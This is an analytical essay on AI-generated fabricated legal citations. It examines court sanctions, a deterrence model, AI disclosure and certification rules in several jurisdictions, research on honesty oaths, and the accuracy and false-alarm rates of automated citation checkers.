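| Change | Filers who skip | Filings inspected | Fabrications filed | Fabrications nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 22% | 22 | 17 |
| Filer's loss doubles to $20,000 | 44% | 11% | 22 | 20 |
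| Inspection cost halves to $55 | 22% | 22% | 11 | 9 |
| Inspector's reward doubles to $10,000 | 22% | 22% | 11 | 9 |
| Better AI halves *q* to 2.5% | 88% | 44% | 22 | 12 |

Doubling the filer's loss leaves the number of fabrications unchanged and halves the number of inspections, so more fabrications go undetected. Making inspections easier or more rewarding halves the number of fabrications filed. In the last row, filers respond to a better chatbot by checking half as often, so what they file is no better than before.

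The result about fines holds only if the filer stands to lose enough. With these figures, a filer who stands to lose less than $2,200 (*c* / *q*) will skip the check even if somebody inspects every filing. The median fine in Rodriguez's list is below that, although fees, unpaid hours and lost work often push the total loss above it. Raising very small penalties could therefore help a lot, even in this model.

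Courts also differ from the model in ways that make fines look more effective. Judges read the main authorities in a brief because they have to decide the case, and they will keep doing so however large the fines become. Suppose they look up the citations in 15% of filings regardless of the fine. With a loss of $10,000, skipping the lookup costs a filer $75 on average, less than the $110 cost of doing it. With a loss of $20,000, skipping costs $150, and every rational filer would check. In practice, judges probably read key cases routinely, while opponents decide brief by brief whether a search is worth the money. Nobody has measured whether either group checks less often after heavy sanctions.

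Another weak assumption is that filers know the odds. A lawyer who believes that a research tool never invents cases sets *q* at zero, so no fine will change the calculation. News of a large penalty might help, but mainly because the lawyer would learn from it that the risk exists.

Even so, the inspector's reward also matters in the game, and a fine usually doesn't raise it, because the money goes to the court and not to the opponent who found the fabrication. A fee award raises both the filer's loss and the opponent's reward, so it should reduce skipping more reliably than a fine of the same size. The effect is limited because fees normally repay time already spent and depend on the filer being able to pay. In Paul's case, Law360's *Byoplanet International, LLC v. Knecht* (2025) reports that two of the people he owed told the court he had missed a 90-day deadline to pay them $36,663.

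For judges, finding a false citation mostly means more work. Lagesen points out that time spent on false citations is taken from other cases. A fixed tariff may reduce that time by leaving less to argue about when the judge sets the amount.

### Whether Rule 11 deters too little

Rodriguez argues that existing sanctions have failed, and some judges agree. In May 2025 a federal court in Indiana fined a lawyer $6,000 in *HoosierVac*, where he had filed invented citations three times. The court said that earlier penalties on other lawyers "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. According to ComplexDiscovery, the court explained that smaller fines had not been enough.

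UIC Law Library counts 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first quarter of 2026, which seems to support them. But counts can rise with AI use even while filers become more careful, so these figures cannot show how many cases there would have been without sanctions. The *HoosierVac* remark also came early. Rodriguez's list of monetary sanctions includes only 13 cases before it, too few for many lawyers to have heard of one. The cases show that sanctions have not stopped the problem, but sanctions may still deter some filers.

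Charlotin's quarterly counts fell after the large penalties of March 2026, but he attributes much of the decline to better models that arrived over the same period.

Oregon might offer a fairer test. A researcher could draw random samples of briefs filed there before and after the tariff of December 2025, check the citations, and compare the change with that in a neighbouring state without a tariff. The court's experience is ambiguous. In April 2026, Lagesen (2026) described *Williams v. Honl* as the latest in a series of cases involving fabricated law, and ordered the lawyers who had filed it to pay $8,044.25 of the other side's fees. But appeals move slowly, so some of the briefs in that series may date from before the tariff.

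Rodriguez proposes several amendments to Rule 11, including one that would let judges award legal fees even when they start the proceedings themselves. This is probably his best proposal, because it rewards the people most able to find fabrications and would help in the many cases in which the judge acts first.

He would also apply the objective test everywhere, so that a lawyer like Schwartz, who represented Cohen, could no longer avoid sanctions by showing an honest mistake. That seems fair, since the rule requires a reasonable inquiry and Schwartz made none. The test would also remove the advantage of never checking citations. But it would change few outcomes if courts already sanction most of the lawyers whose cases reach a formal decision.

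Rodriguez's most debatable proposal is to remove the 21-day withdrawal period for court papers that cite nonexistent authorities. He compares the period to a gag order on the opponent, which is too strong. The rule delays only the motion for sanctions, and an opponent can expose the fake cases immediately in a reply brief, as Avianca's lawyers did. He acknowledges this, but points out that an opponent who does so gives up the chance to recover fees under the rule. An opponent who waits also gets nothing for finding the problem if the filer withdraws the paper in time.

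The argument for keeping the period is that it encourages quick correction. A false citation that is withdrawn within three weeks does much less damage than one a lawyer defends for months. Rodriguez's draft would keep some of that incentive by letting judges consider withdrawal when they set the penalty. A simpler compromise would keep the protection for filers who withdraw promptly but make them pay for the opponent's search.

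He also asks the committee that drafts the federal rules to define a reasonable inquiry. Lawyers would have to confirm that each authority exists and supports the point it is cited for, and could not delegate this to a colleague or a machine. That would leave less room for excuses like those in *Cohen* and *Lacey*. Taken literally, the rule would also make every lawyer who signs a filing repeat the same checks, when one named person doing them properly might be enough.

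### Repeat offenders, firms and people without lawyers

Many repeat offenders had received only warnings when they cited invented cases again, so they are weaker evidence that deterrence fails than they appear. Paul had not yet paid anything when he filed most of his later fabrications. In the New York case *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a lawyer and his client cited at least 23 invented cases across five appeal filings, more than half of them after the bank had raised the problem. Rovini (2026), in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, reports that the court fined the lawyer $7,500 in total and the client $2,500. Lawyers who started checking after a warning don't appear in these records a second time, so the records can't show how often warnings work.

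A few lawyers continue their misconduct even after severe punishment. In August 2025, a federal trial court suspended one of the two lawyers in *Whiting* for five years for lying to it, while he was still working on the appeals that led to his $15,000 fine. Another fine is unlikely to change such a lawyer's behavior, but removing him from practice protects future clients whether or not it deters anyone.

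Law firms have more control over their lawyers than a court does, but a written policy may not be enough. Staff in Ghiorso's office broke its existing rule against drafting with AI. The firm in *Johnson v. Dunn* also had a policy on AI use, and the judge spared the firm because she thought it had acted reasonably. By contrast, a Chicago court penalized the firm in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, where a brief misrepresented the law 14 times. UIC Law Library reports that the court ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and her firm to pay $49,500.

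It seems unfair to fine a firm that did all it reasonably could. But if a written policy is enough to avoid liability, firms have an incentive to write one and little incentive to see whether anyone follows it. A better test would be whether the firm checked that its lawyers followed the policy, for instance by asking for printouts of cited cases or looking up the citations in a few briefs each month.

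Fines are least likely to deter self-represented litigants, who have no licence to lose and may have little money. Many will never file another brief, and they are unlikely to read court opinions about other people's mistakes. The general counsel of the Oregon State Bar told OPB (*Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*, 2026) that people often don't know that AI is inventing the cases. Litigants who don't know this can't weigh the risk of a penalty before they file.

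Some litigants know that their methods can produce fabricated citations. In May 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals (2026) fined a plaintiff $500 after she admitted learning, before the case reached the judges, that her research and writing method carried this risk. Her brief contained several fabricated or irrelevant citations, so the court seems to have fined her less than its standard fines for lawyers would require. The lower fine is understandable, but some people can't pay even $500, and for others it is a small price for delaying an eviction or a foreclosure.

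A court can also dismiss the case, which deters even people who have no money to pay a fine. The Oregon Supreme Court dismissed one petition over false citations in 2026, but in another case it fined a party $500 and let them file a corrected document. Dismissal can be far out of proportion to the mistake, since a person may lose a home or a valid claim because of a chatbot's error. If ignorance is the main cause, a plain warning on the filing form would probably prevent more fabrications than a harsher penalty.

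## Disclosure and certification rules

Courts sanction fabricated citations only after they have been filed and noticed, but many courts also have rules that apply at the time of filing. Disclosure rules require filers to say whether they used AI. Certification rules require them to state that their citations exist and are accurate, whatever tool they used. A third kind of rule would require filers to prove this with a link to each source or a copy of it. These rules differ most in how easily a reader can tell whether the filer has complied.

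| Rule | How it could reduce fabrications | How a reader can tell whether the filer complied |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Opponents and judges look harder at documents written with AI | Usually impossible, unless the filer admits using AI or an obvious error gives it away |
| Certification | The filer is reminded to check and can't plead ignorance of the duty | Look up the citations |
| Proof | The filer has to open each source to link to it or copy it | Open the link or the copy |

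Some judges combine disclosure with certification. José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires anyone who drafts with generative AI to disclose it, mark the passages drafted with it, explain which tool they used and how, and certify that they verified every citation. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, quotes his order. It also describes a New South Wales rule under which authors who use AI in written submissions must verify, in the submissions themselves, that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. Both requirements apply only when someone uses AI, so a filer who conceals that use can also omit the certificate.

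### Canada's Federal Court

Since 20 December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has told parties to declare in the first paragraph of a document if they used AI to generate new content in it, according to Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024).

The Federal Court's revised notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (May 2024), explained the duty in more detail. Filers must make a declaration when the AI's role "resembles that of a co-author", and they can limit the declaration to particular paragraphs. They don't have to declare a tool that only suggested changes for a person to consider and make by hand. The court urges filers to verify AI-generated content but does not require them to certify that they have. The notice covers both lawyers and people without lawyers. Lawyers already owe duties to the court,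 but the judges thought it unfair to impose special AI duties only on people who represent themselves.

Hardly anyone complied with the Federal Court's requirement to declare AI use. In November 2024, Schmitz's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (2024) reported that the court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French. Two judges had just posted videos explaining what filers must declare. Chief Justice Paul Crampton later put the 2024 total at "only three or four" out of almost 28,000 filings, according to National Magazine's *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'*. The Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) put the count at four or five by May 2025. The same minutes record that over half of the attendees at a recent immigration meeting said they used AI.

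We can't tell from that show of hands how many declarations were missing, because many uses of AI don't require one. But if one filing in a hundred had contained AI-generated content, the court should have received about 280 declarations in 2024. Three or four declarations would mean that only a little over 1% of those filers complied.

Crampton suggested that lawyers were not using AI, did not know about the notice, or were deliberately ignoring it. The first explanation is hard to believe. The second probably explains a good deal, although the videos don't seem to have helped much.

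Even a lawyer who knows the notice well has little reason to comply. The court promises not to hold a declaration against anyone, but Crampton describes the purpose of declarations as letting the other side pay more attention to the citations and evidence, so making one invites closer inspection. Saying nothing is usually safe, because nobody can tell from a well-checked brief that a chatbot drafted it.

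The boundary is also hard to apply. In his video, Justice Alan Diner said that a lawyer who asks generative AI for the leading cases must declare that use, even after confirming that every case is real. He also said the duty does not cover legal research software. Lawyers who use the AI features in Westlaw or Lexis could reasonably be unsure which instruction applies to them.

The Federal Court eventually penalised an immigration lawyer for failing to disclose AI use. *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025) reports that an associate judge ordered him to pay $100 personally in June 2025. The court had noticed his AI use because his written argument cited two fake cases. In October, days before he retired, Chief Justice Crampton warned that the court might impose larger costs awards or start contempt proceedings.

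Larger awards would not deter a lawyer who checks every citation but doesn't disclose using a chatbot, because nothing in the brief would reveal it. If the court discovers undisclosed AI use mainly through fake citations, the disclosure rule works as an extra penalty for fabrication. The rule could still deter some careless filers, and it gives judges another ground for a sanction, but it doesn't give opponents the advance warning that the court wanted.

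### When a declaration helps the reader

The warning would be valuable if people gave it. Crampton points out that readers otherwise tend to assume that a cited case exists and that the lawyer has described it accurately. A reader with limited time could use declarations to decide which filings to check first.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a court receives 1,000 filings, and opponents and law clerks have time to look up the citations in 100 of them. On average, 5% of AI-assisted filings contain a fabricated citation, and other filings never do.

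| Situation | AI-assisted filings | Filings with a declaration | Filings with a fabrication | Found by checking 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No declarations | 300 | 0 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Every AI user makes one | 300 | 300 | 15 | 5 |
| Only the most careful users make one | 300 | 100 | 15 | 1 |
| Nearly everyone uses AI, and every user makes one | 960 | 960 | 48 | 5 |

If everyone complies, checkers find more than three times as many fabrications as they would by choosing filings at random. If only careful users make declarations, checkers who rely on those declarations do worse than random. In that example, one of the 100 declared filings contains a fabrication, compared with 14 of the 200 whose authors made no declaration. When nearly everyone uses AI, almost every filing has a declaration, and checkers find about 10% of the fabrications, the same as without declarations.

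Disclosure can therefore burden honest users while careless ones escape attention, and it becomes less useful as AI spreads. More detailed declarations would help somewhat, because a reader who knows that a chatbot wrote paragraphs 20 to 30 can check those first, even if every brief contains some AI text. In the federal courts of northern Texas, filers must disclose generative AI on a brief's first page, and the judge can order them to identify the generated passages. But filers would have to keep track of which sentences came from the tool, which gets harder with every round of editing.

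A ban on AI has the same enforcement problem. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) describes a federal judge in Illinois who prohibits using AI to draft memoranda. A lawyer could still ask a chatbot for cases, write the memorandum unaided and cite a case the chatbot invented. The Illinois Supreme Court has advised judges not to require disclosure, but its guidance isn't binding and several require it anyway.

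### Why England exempted lawyers' arguments

The Civil Justice Council considered similar objections and decided against a general declaration for lawyers. In its February 2026 consultation paper, the Council said that AI was becoming so integrated into legal tools that it might soon be hard to tell when a lawyer had used it. A declaration could also create more questions for the court and more delay. The working group proposed that a written argument need only name the lawyer taking professional responsibility for it.

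The final report, published that October, kept this position. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the working group also rejected a general requirement to name the AI tool. The consultation paper had raised the concern that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility onto it. Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026) adds that the group decided against making parties ask permission to use AI.

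Evidence is treated differently from briefs. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Experts could use AI but would have to give enough detail for others to test their evidence. Treating evidence differently makes sense because anyone can look up a citation without knowing who wrote the brief, but a reader can't easily tell whether the words in a witness statement are the witness's own.

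None of this is in force yet. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules still has to draft the practice direction that the Council recommended. The plan also relies on professional duties, so it doesn't cover people without lawyers, who account for most of the British cases in Lee's tracker. They were outside the working group's remit, but the group asked the Council to consider guidance for them urgently. The consultation paper suggested that a declaration might at least alert the court to a self-represented litigant's AI use, but acknowledged that people might ignore the requirement.

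### Florida's rule for every signer

Florida chose certification and applied it to everyone who signs a court filing. The Supreme Court of Florida explained why in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), an order issued on 28 May together with a change to the state's court rules. Several judicial circuits had made filers disclose AI use and certify that their documents were accurate. The court called those local orders reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork" of obligations across the state.

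Anyone who signs a Florida court filing, lawyer or not, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". If that is untrue, a judge can impose a sanction, from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal of the case, after giving the signer notice and a chance to respond. Local courts can no longer impose their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, but they can still warn people about AI. The rule took effect on 15 June 2026, and the court accepted public comments until 11 August.

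A judge can decide whether someone has broken this rule without finding out who or what wrote the document. The new clause about authorities is also stricter than the rest of the Florida rule. Signers vouch that a document has good grounds only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause has no such qualification. Read literally, it would cover even an honest mistake like the one in *Cohen*, though judges may still consider honesty when they choose a penalty.

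The phrase "accurately cited" is less clear. A citation with a wrong name or number plainly fails that requirement, but courts may have to decide whether citing a real case for a point it does not support also fails it.

The bigger weakness is that signers make the representation automatically, so a lawyer who has never heard of the amendment can sign a brief as before. National Law Review argues that certificates add little in practice to what Rule 11 already requires, and LoDuca's sworn statement in *Mata* supports that view. The Florida rule probably does more to simplify sanctions than to prompt checks. For self-represented litigants, the warnings that local courts may still give could matter more than the rule.

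### Ontario's certificate

The Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to the Rules of Civil Procedure (O. Reg 384/24)* (2024) explains that since 1 December 2024 every factum, or written legal argument, filed in Ontario must come with a separate certificate that the filer is satisfied that every cited authority is authentic. The lawyer or self-represented litigant can sign it or authorise someone else to do so. A separate certificate is a clearer reminder than a signature with a legal meaning attached, but two cases before Justice Myers, a Toronto judge, show its limits.

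In *Ko v. Li*, a lawyer filed a factum containing fake citations and broken links. Kosa and Maitman-Markowski (2025) report in *The Saga of Ko v. Li* that she acknowledged using AI, apologised and withdrew the factum, which at first seemed enough to avoid a finding of contempt. She also told the court that a student under her supervision had prepared the factum. She later admitted in writing that she had been untruthful at a hearing, and Justice Myers asked Ontario's Attorney General to prosecute a contempt proceeding.

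Myers recalls that referral in *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc.* (2026), an Ontario Superior Court of Justice case that he thought might involve "the next generation of AI hallucinations". A lawyer's reply factum gave correct citations to real cases, but seven paragraphs contained invented quotations from them. One attributed a passage about the limits of arbitration to a leading Supreme Court of Canada decision that contains nothing like it.

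The lawyer filed the factum in November 2025 without the required certificate. Myers decided the motion on 7 January 2026 and asked about the certificate three weeks later, after the other side pointed out apparent hallucinations. A missing certificate is easier to notice than an invented case. A court office could refuse any factum without one, but that check would prove only that the filer had included the required wording.

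A certificate might not have stopped these quotations, because every case was real and a filer who read "authenticity" narrowly could have signed truthfully. Gardiner Roberts' *Factum containing fake case law likely generated by AI* takes the broader view that lawyers must at least check that the links lead to real cases and that those cases support the argument. The certificate would be safer if it explicitly mentioned quotations and whether the cases support the argument.

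The lawyer denied using AI and blamed carelessness and misreading. Myers could not understand how anyone could produce seven invented quotations that way, but he had no way to examine computer records to find out. He made no finding about AI and referred the matter to the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates lawyers. Deciding whether the lawyer had broken a disclosure rule would have required knowing whether the lawyer used AI. Reading the cases was enough to show that the quotations were false either way.

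### What honesty pledges can do

A certificate might also work psychologically, by making people less willing to cheat. In 2012, five researchers reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. All five later joined a team that tried to reproduce the result. The team's paper, *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), describes six studies with 5,794 participants, who could earn more by exaggerating their scores on tasks such as solving anagrams or rolling dice.

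Signing first made no detectable difference in any of the studies. The sixth repeated one of the original experiments with 1,235 people instead of 101. The team also found a problem in the 2012 field experiment, which had asked insurance customers to report their mileage. The two groups' average odometer readings differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, although customers had supposedly been assigned at random. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021.

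Canada's Federal Court puts its declaration in the first paragraph, which is convenient for readers but, on this evidence, unlikely to make filers more honest. The studies provide much less evidence on whether a certificate is better than none, because they mostly compared two places to sign. Two experiments found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing, but Kristal and colleagues consider that too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

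*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, direct test of that question, in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online tax game for money. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths, while others took none. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect. Neither experts nor members of the public correctly predicted which oaths would work best. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports seven further studies, also found that oaths can help, though the effect is small.

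An effect of this size would be worthwhile in court, since a certificate takes almost no effort. In the earlier inspection example, a certificate that cut the share of filers who skip the lookup by 8.5 percentage points would reduce fabrications from 22 to about 18 per 1,000 filings.

But players in the tax game knew what they had earned and chose whether to lie about it, whereas many of the lawyers who filed invented cases believed the cases were real. A promise to be honest would have helped those lawyers only if it had prompted them to check. Lawyers also sign documents constantly, and familiar wording may lose whatever effect it had the first time.

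This is a reason to make certificates specific. A lawyer who has checked nothing can sincerely state that the citations are accurate, but would be deliberately lying if they signed "I opened every cited case in a legal database and found each quotation in it". The successful oaths reduced this kind of lying. Courts could test the idea by randomly varying the wording on their electronic filing forms and then checking a sample of the documents.

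### Links and copies

A rule requiring proof would rely less on the filer's word. The National Law Review article proposes that lawyers attach a copy of every case they cite, and suggests that filing systems could automatically compare the copies with the citations. A lawyer has to find a case to attach a genuine copy, so filing would include checking that the case exists. Lawyers should already be opening the cases they cite, and saving each one takes little extra time.

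In *Mata*, Schwartz supplied opinions that ChatGPT had written, so the article is wrong to argue that an invented case could never pass because it would have no text to attach. A current chatbot could probably produce much better forgeries. A rule of this kind should therefore require copies from a recognised legal database, or links to one.

Filers can also supply useless links. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal Summaries (September 22–26, 2025)* (2025) describes an Ontario appeal in which a non-lawyer wanted to represent a corporation. The filings contained nonexistent cases, invented quotations and links to "wholly irrelevant documents". The court dismissed the motion to let the non-lawyer act and gave the corporation 30 days to hire a lawyer.

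Even a bad link saves the reader time, because it fails as soon as someone clicks it. In the earlier example, the opponent took 78 minutes to check a motion's eleven citations. Opening eleven links at 20 seconds each would take less than four minutes. The opponent could then ask the filer for working links to the missing cases, without having to prove that the cases don't exist. In the inspection game, quicker checks led to fewer fabrications.

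Requiring a copy of or link to each cited decision creates practical difficulties. Some decisions are available only in paid databases, so a self-represented litigant may be unable to get a copy and an opponent may be unable to open the link. Attaching eleven 15-page opinions would also add 165 pages to a brief. A sensible rule would require a link where a free version exists and a copy otherwise, and would let filers who can't obtain either explain where they found the citation.

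Links would not have been enough in *Kapahi*, because every cited case was real. Myers noticed that the citations lacked the paragraph numbers that lawyers usually give with a quotation. Requiring a paragraph or page number for every quotation would have forced the lawyer either to find the words or to invent a location that anyone could check in seconds. If the requirement also covered paraphrases, an opponent would still have to judge whether the passage supported the argument, but would not have to search a long opinion for it.

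## Software that checks citations

Links and page numbers help readers check citations faster, but software can look up the citations automatically. Checking eleven citations takes a lawyer about 22 minutes by hand and takes software less than one minute. Software is good at catching fabricated citations but less reliable at catching misrepresented authorities. It also raises false alarms, which quickly outnumber the real errors because most citations are genuine.

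### How a lookup works

Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, offers a free service that programs can use to look up citations. Lissner announced it in 2024 in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, when its database held nearly ten million citations. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* now gives the total as 18,119,492. A program sends the service a block of text, up to about 50 pages long, which the service processes in four steps.

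1. A tool called Eyecite searches the text for anything shaped like a citation, meaning a volume number, a reporter and a page.
2. It converts the reporter to its standard abbreviation, so "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644".
3. The service searches the database for a decision at that volume, reporter and page.
4. It returns a code for each citation, with the record of any case that matches.

| Result | Code | Example | What it means |
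|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 200 | 576 U.S. 644 | The database has a case there, *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
| Not found | 404 | 1 U.S. 200 | The reporter is real, but the database has no match |
| Unrecognised | 400 | 33 Umbrella 422 | The text looks like a citation, but no known reporter has that name |
| Ambiguous | 300 | 1 H. 150 | "H." could mean three different reporters, and two of them have a case there |

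The service would probably report *Varghese*, cited as 925 F.3d 1339, as not found, even though volume 925 has a page 1339. It seems to match citations to the first page of a decision, and page 1339 is in the middle of *J.D. v. Azar*. A program used by Liu and colleagues got the same result when it looked up 130 S. Ct. 608, a page inside a real Supreme Court decision. The lookup worked with the decision's first page, 599.

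The service matches numbers and reporters, so users still have to compare the case names. One of the ChatGPT models that Liu and colleagues tested cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, but the case that starts there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A program that checked only whether a case exists at that location would have accepted the citation.

Comparing case names is difficult because lawyers abbreviate them. A review on Xira describes a checker that marked a genuine citation to *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice* as invalid. The database had spelled out "United States Department of Justice", and the program scored the two names as only 71.7% similar. The reviewer didn't mind, preferring a cautious checker. A strict comparison also catches typing errors, such as "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin* in one of the old briefs that Liu and colleagues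 used. This helps lawyers proofread drafts but distracts judges who want to know whether a case is invented.

The service does not look up statutes, law journal articles or "id.", the abbreviation lawyers use to cite the same source again.

### Why "not found" does not mean invented

Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about 10%. None of the unmatched citations could have come from ChatGPT, which did not exist yet.

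Most of the missing citations used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The two companies give their own numbers to decisions in their databases, including many that no printed reporter contains. For example, "2006 WL 644442" is a 2006 ruling by a federal court in South Carolina. CourtListener may have the text of such a ruling without its Westlaw number. A missing Westlaw number is therefore weak evidence of fabrication, much weaker than a missing "F.3d" citation, because most of CourtListener's gaps are outside that reporter.

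AI checkers handle these gaps very differently. Liu and colleagues' test set contained 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, flagged 11% when running on Opus 4.8. Claude Code often looked for the opinion itself instead of relying on the number. Finding the opinion confirms that the case exists but not that the number belongs to it. GPT-5 confirmed the South Carolina ruling through a web search that found another federal court's decision citing it.

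A mention in a court document is less reliable evidence that a case exists than it used to be. Judge Castel's order in *Mata* reprints the whole *Varghese* opinion, and many later rulings quote the invented cases they condemn. A program that accepts any such mention as proof could mark an invented case as real, even when the ruling that mentions it says the case is fake.

Naboulsi had a similar problem when checking the models' citations to papers and cases. On a hand-checked sample, database lookups alone gave the right label only 46% of the time. They could not show whether a missing source was invented or just not covered by the databases, or whether a real source supported the claim. Naboulsi had to send almost 32,000 unresolved citations to a language model that could search the web.

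### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a checker catches 95% of invented citations and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If it examines 1,000 citations, of which 10 are invented, it will flag on average 9.5 of the invented ones and 49.5 of the 990 genuine ones. Only 9.5 of its 59 flags are right, a precision of 16%.

The same checker can look excellent or terrible depending on how many of the citations are invented.

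| Invented citations per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 66 (about the rate for GPT-5.1) | 63 | 47 | 57% |
| 250 (about the rate for GPT-3.5) | 237.5 | 37.5 | 86% |

A lawyer who runs the checker on an unedited chatbot draft can take its flags seriously, but if a court runs it on every brief, most of the flags will be false alarms.

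Improving the checker's recall so that it caught all 10 invented citations would raise its precision only from 16% to 17%. Cutting the false flags from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 66%. A crude program that reported every "not found" as an invention would wrongly flag about 10% of genuine citations, so its precision would be 9% even if it caught all 10 fabrications.

Low precision is tolerable if somebody looks at the flags before acting on them. At the earlier rates of two minutes to find a real case and half an hour to rule out an invented one, checking all 1,000 citations by hand would take 38 hours, while checking only the 59 flags would take about six and a half. The false flags probably take longer to resolve than the average real citation, but even at ten minutes each, the total would be 13 hours. Checking only the flags therefore saves at least 25 hours but misses one invented citation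 in twenty.

Acting on flags automatically would be a mistake. If false flags are independent, a brief with eleven genuine citations has a 43% chance of getting at least one false flag, so a filing system that rejected flagged briefs would turn away many honest filers. Readers who find five false alarms for every real error may also stop opening the flagged cases, just as lawyers stop checking a research tool that has usually been right.

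### When the case is real

Even software that looked up every citation perfectly would have passed some of the worst ones in the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). Mike Sethi, an immigration lawyer in California, had filed an opening brief for a family seeking asylum. The brief cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". His firm employed unlicensed law graduates to write the legal arguments, and no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. In their answering brief, the government's lawyers did not point out the fake cases.

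Sethi later asked to correct what he called typographical errors by replacing the two cases with *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Both exist, but neither supported his argument. He had cited "Eduardo" to show that reports on conditions in a country can corroborate a person's fear of persecution. *Udo* mentions such reports once, to distinguish an earlier case in which they had "little probative value". He had cited "Lay" on evidence from witnesses who can't appear, a subject *Lai* does not discuss.

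The corrected citations would have passed an existence check, but the brief would have been just as misleading. Software that repairs citations by finding the closest real name could make the same mistake. "Lay" is one letter away from "Lai", so a program might suggest the same replacement that Sethi chose.

The judges wrote that a competent lawyer must confirm that the cases are real and roughly on topic, but "must also read and reason". They suspended Sethi and his colleague William Rounds from practising before the court for six months and imposed monetary sanctions, largely because the two had repeatedly misled the court about where the errors came from. They also warned that inaccurate descriptions of real cases may be more dangerous than fabrications in the long run, because they are harder to notice.

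A misrepresented authority appears in 933 of the recorded matters, or 42% of the total that Demir cites. Many of those filings also contained fabricated citations, so looking up the citations would still have given the court a reason to examine the filings more closely.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists two more kinds of mistake that a lookup misses. The first is citing a decision that later courts have overturned. To catch this, a lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks how courts have since treated a decision. The second is an argument that concedes too much, which only a lawyer who knows the client is likely to notice.

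### How well software checks support

Language models can take over some of the reading. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026) describes a commercial product from BriefCatch that sensibly divides the work between fixed rules and a language model. The rules check volumes, courts and case names against legal databases. The model then checks whether each quotation appears in the opinion and whether the opinion supports the point it is cited for. The product labels every citation green, yellow or red.

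The most detailed public test of such systems is the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. It contains 1,300 short passages. They took 1,000 from the old appeal briefs and planted errors in half of those. The other 300 are descriptions of real cases that language models had written for an earlier study, and only 42 of these turned out to be right. There are five kinds of error:

- a citation that leads to no case
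- a case name that belongs to a different citation
- a wrong page number within the right case
- a quotation with one or two words changed
- a false description of what the case decided

Liu and colleagues ran each model as an agent that could look up citations, search the web, open opinions and search inside them, with a limit of 30 steps per passage. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors in the 390 test passages, compared with 58.2% without tools, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found fewer of the errors, 62.8%, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. Both models are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026.

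| Planted error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| False description of the case | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |

GPT-5's perfect score on nonexistent citations is limited evidence that it can catch the ones chatbots invent. Liu and colleagues used reporters that do not exist to ensure that each citation was false, whereas chatbots usually invent a case in a real reporter, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*. The wrong-name errors are a better test of whether GPT-5 can catch such cases, and it caught all of those errors too.

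The precision figures are also inflated because about a quarter of the benchmark's citations contain an error, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is not a realistic rate. If the test passages had the same share of errors, GPT-5 produced about 40 false flags for every 100 correct citations, and Claude Code about six. At those rates, if ten in 1,000 citations contained errors, precision would fall to about 2% for GPT-5 and 9% for Claude Code. These estimates are rough because the agents flagged pieces of text rather than whole citations, and errors of all five kinds together may well affect more than 1% of the citations in real filings. Still, neither agent could have screened ordinary briefs without producing an overwhelming number of false alarms.

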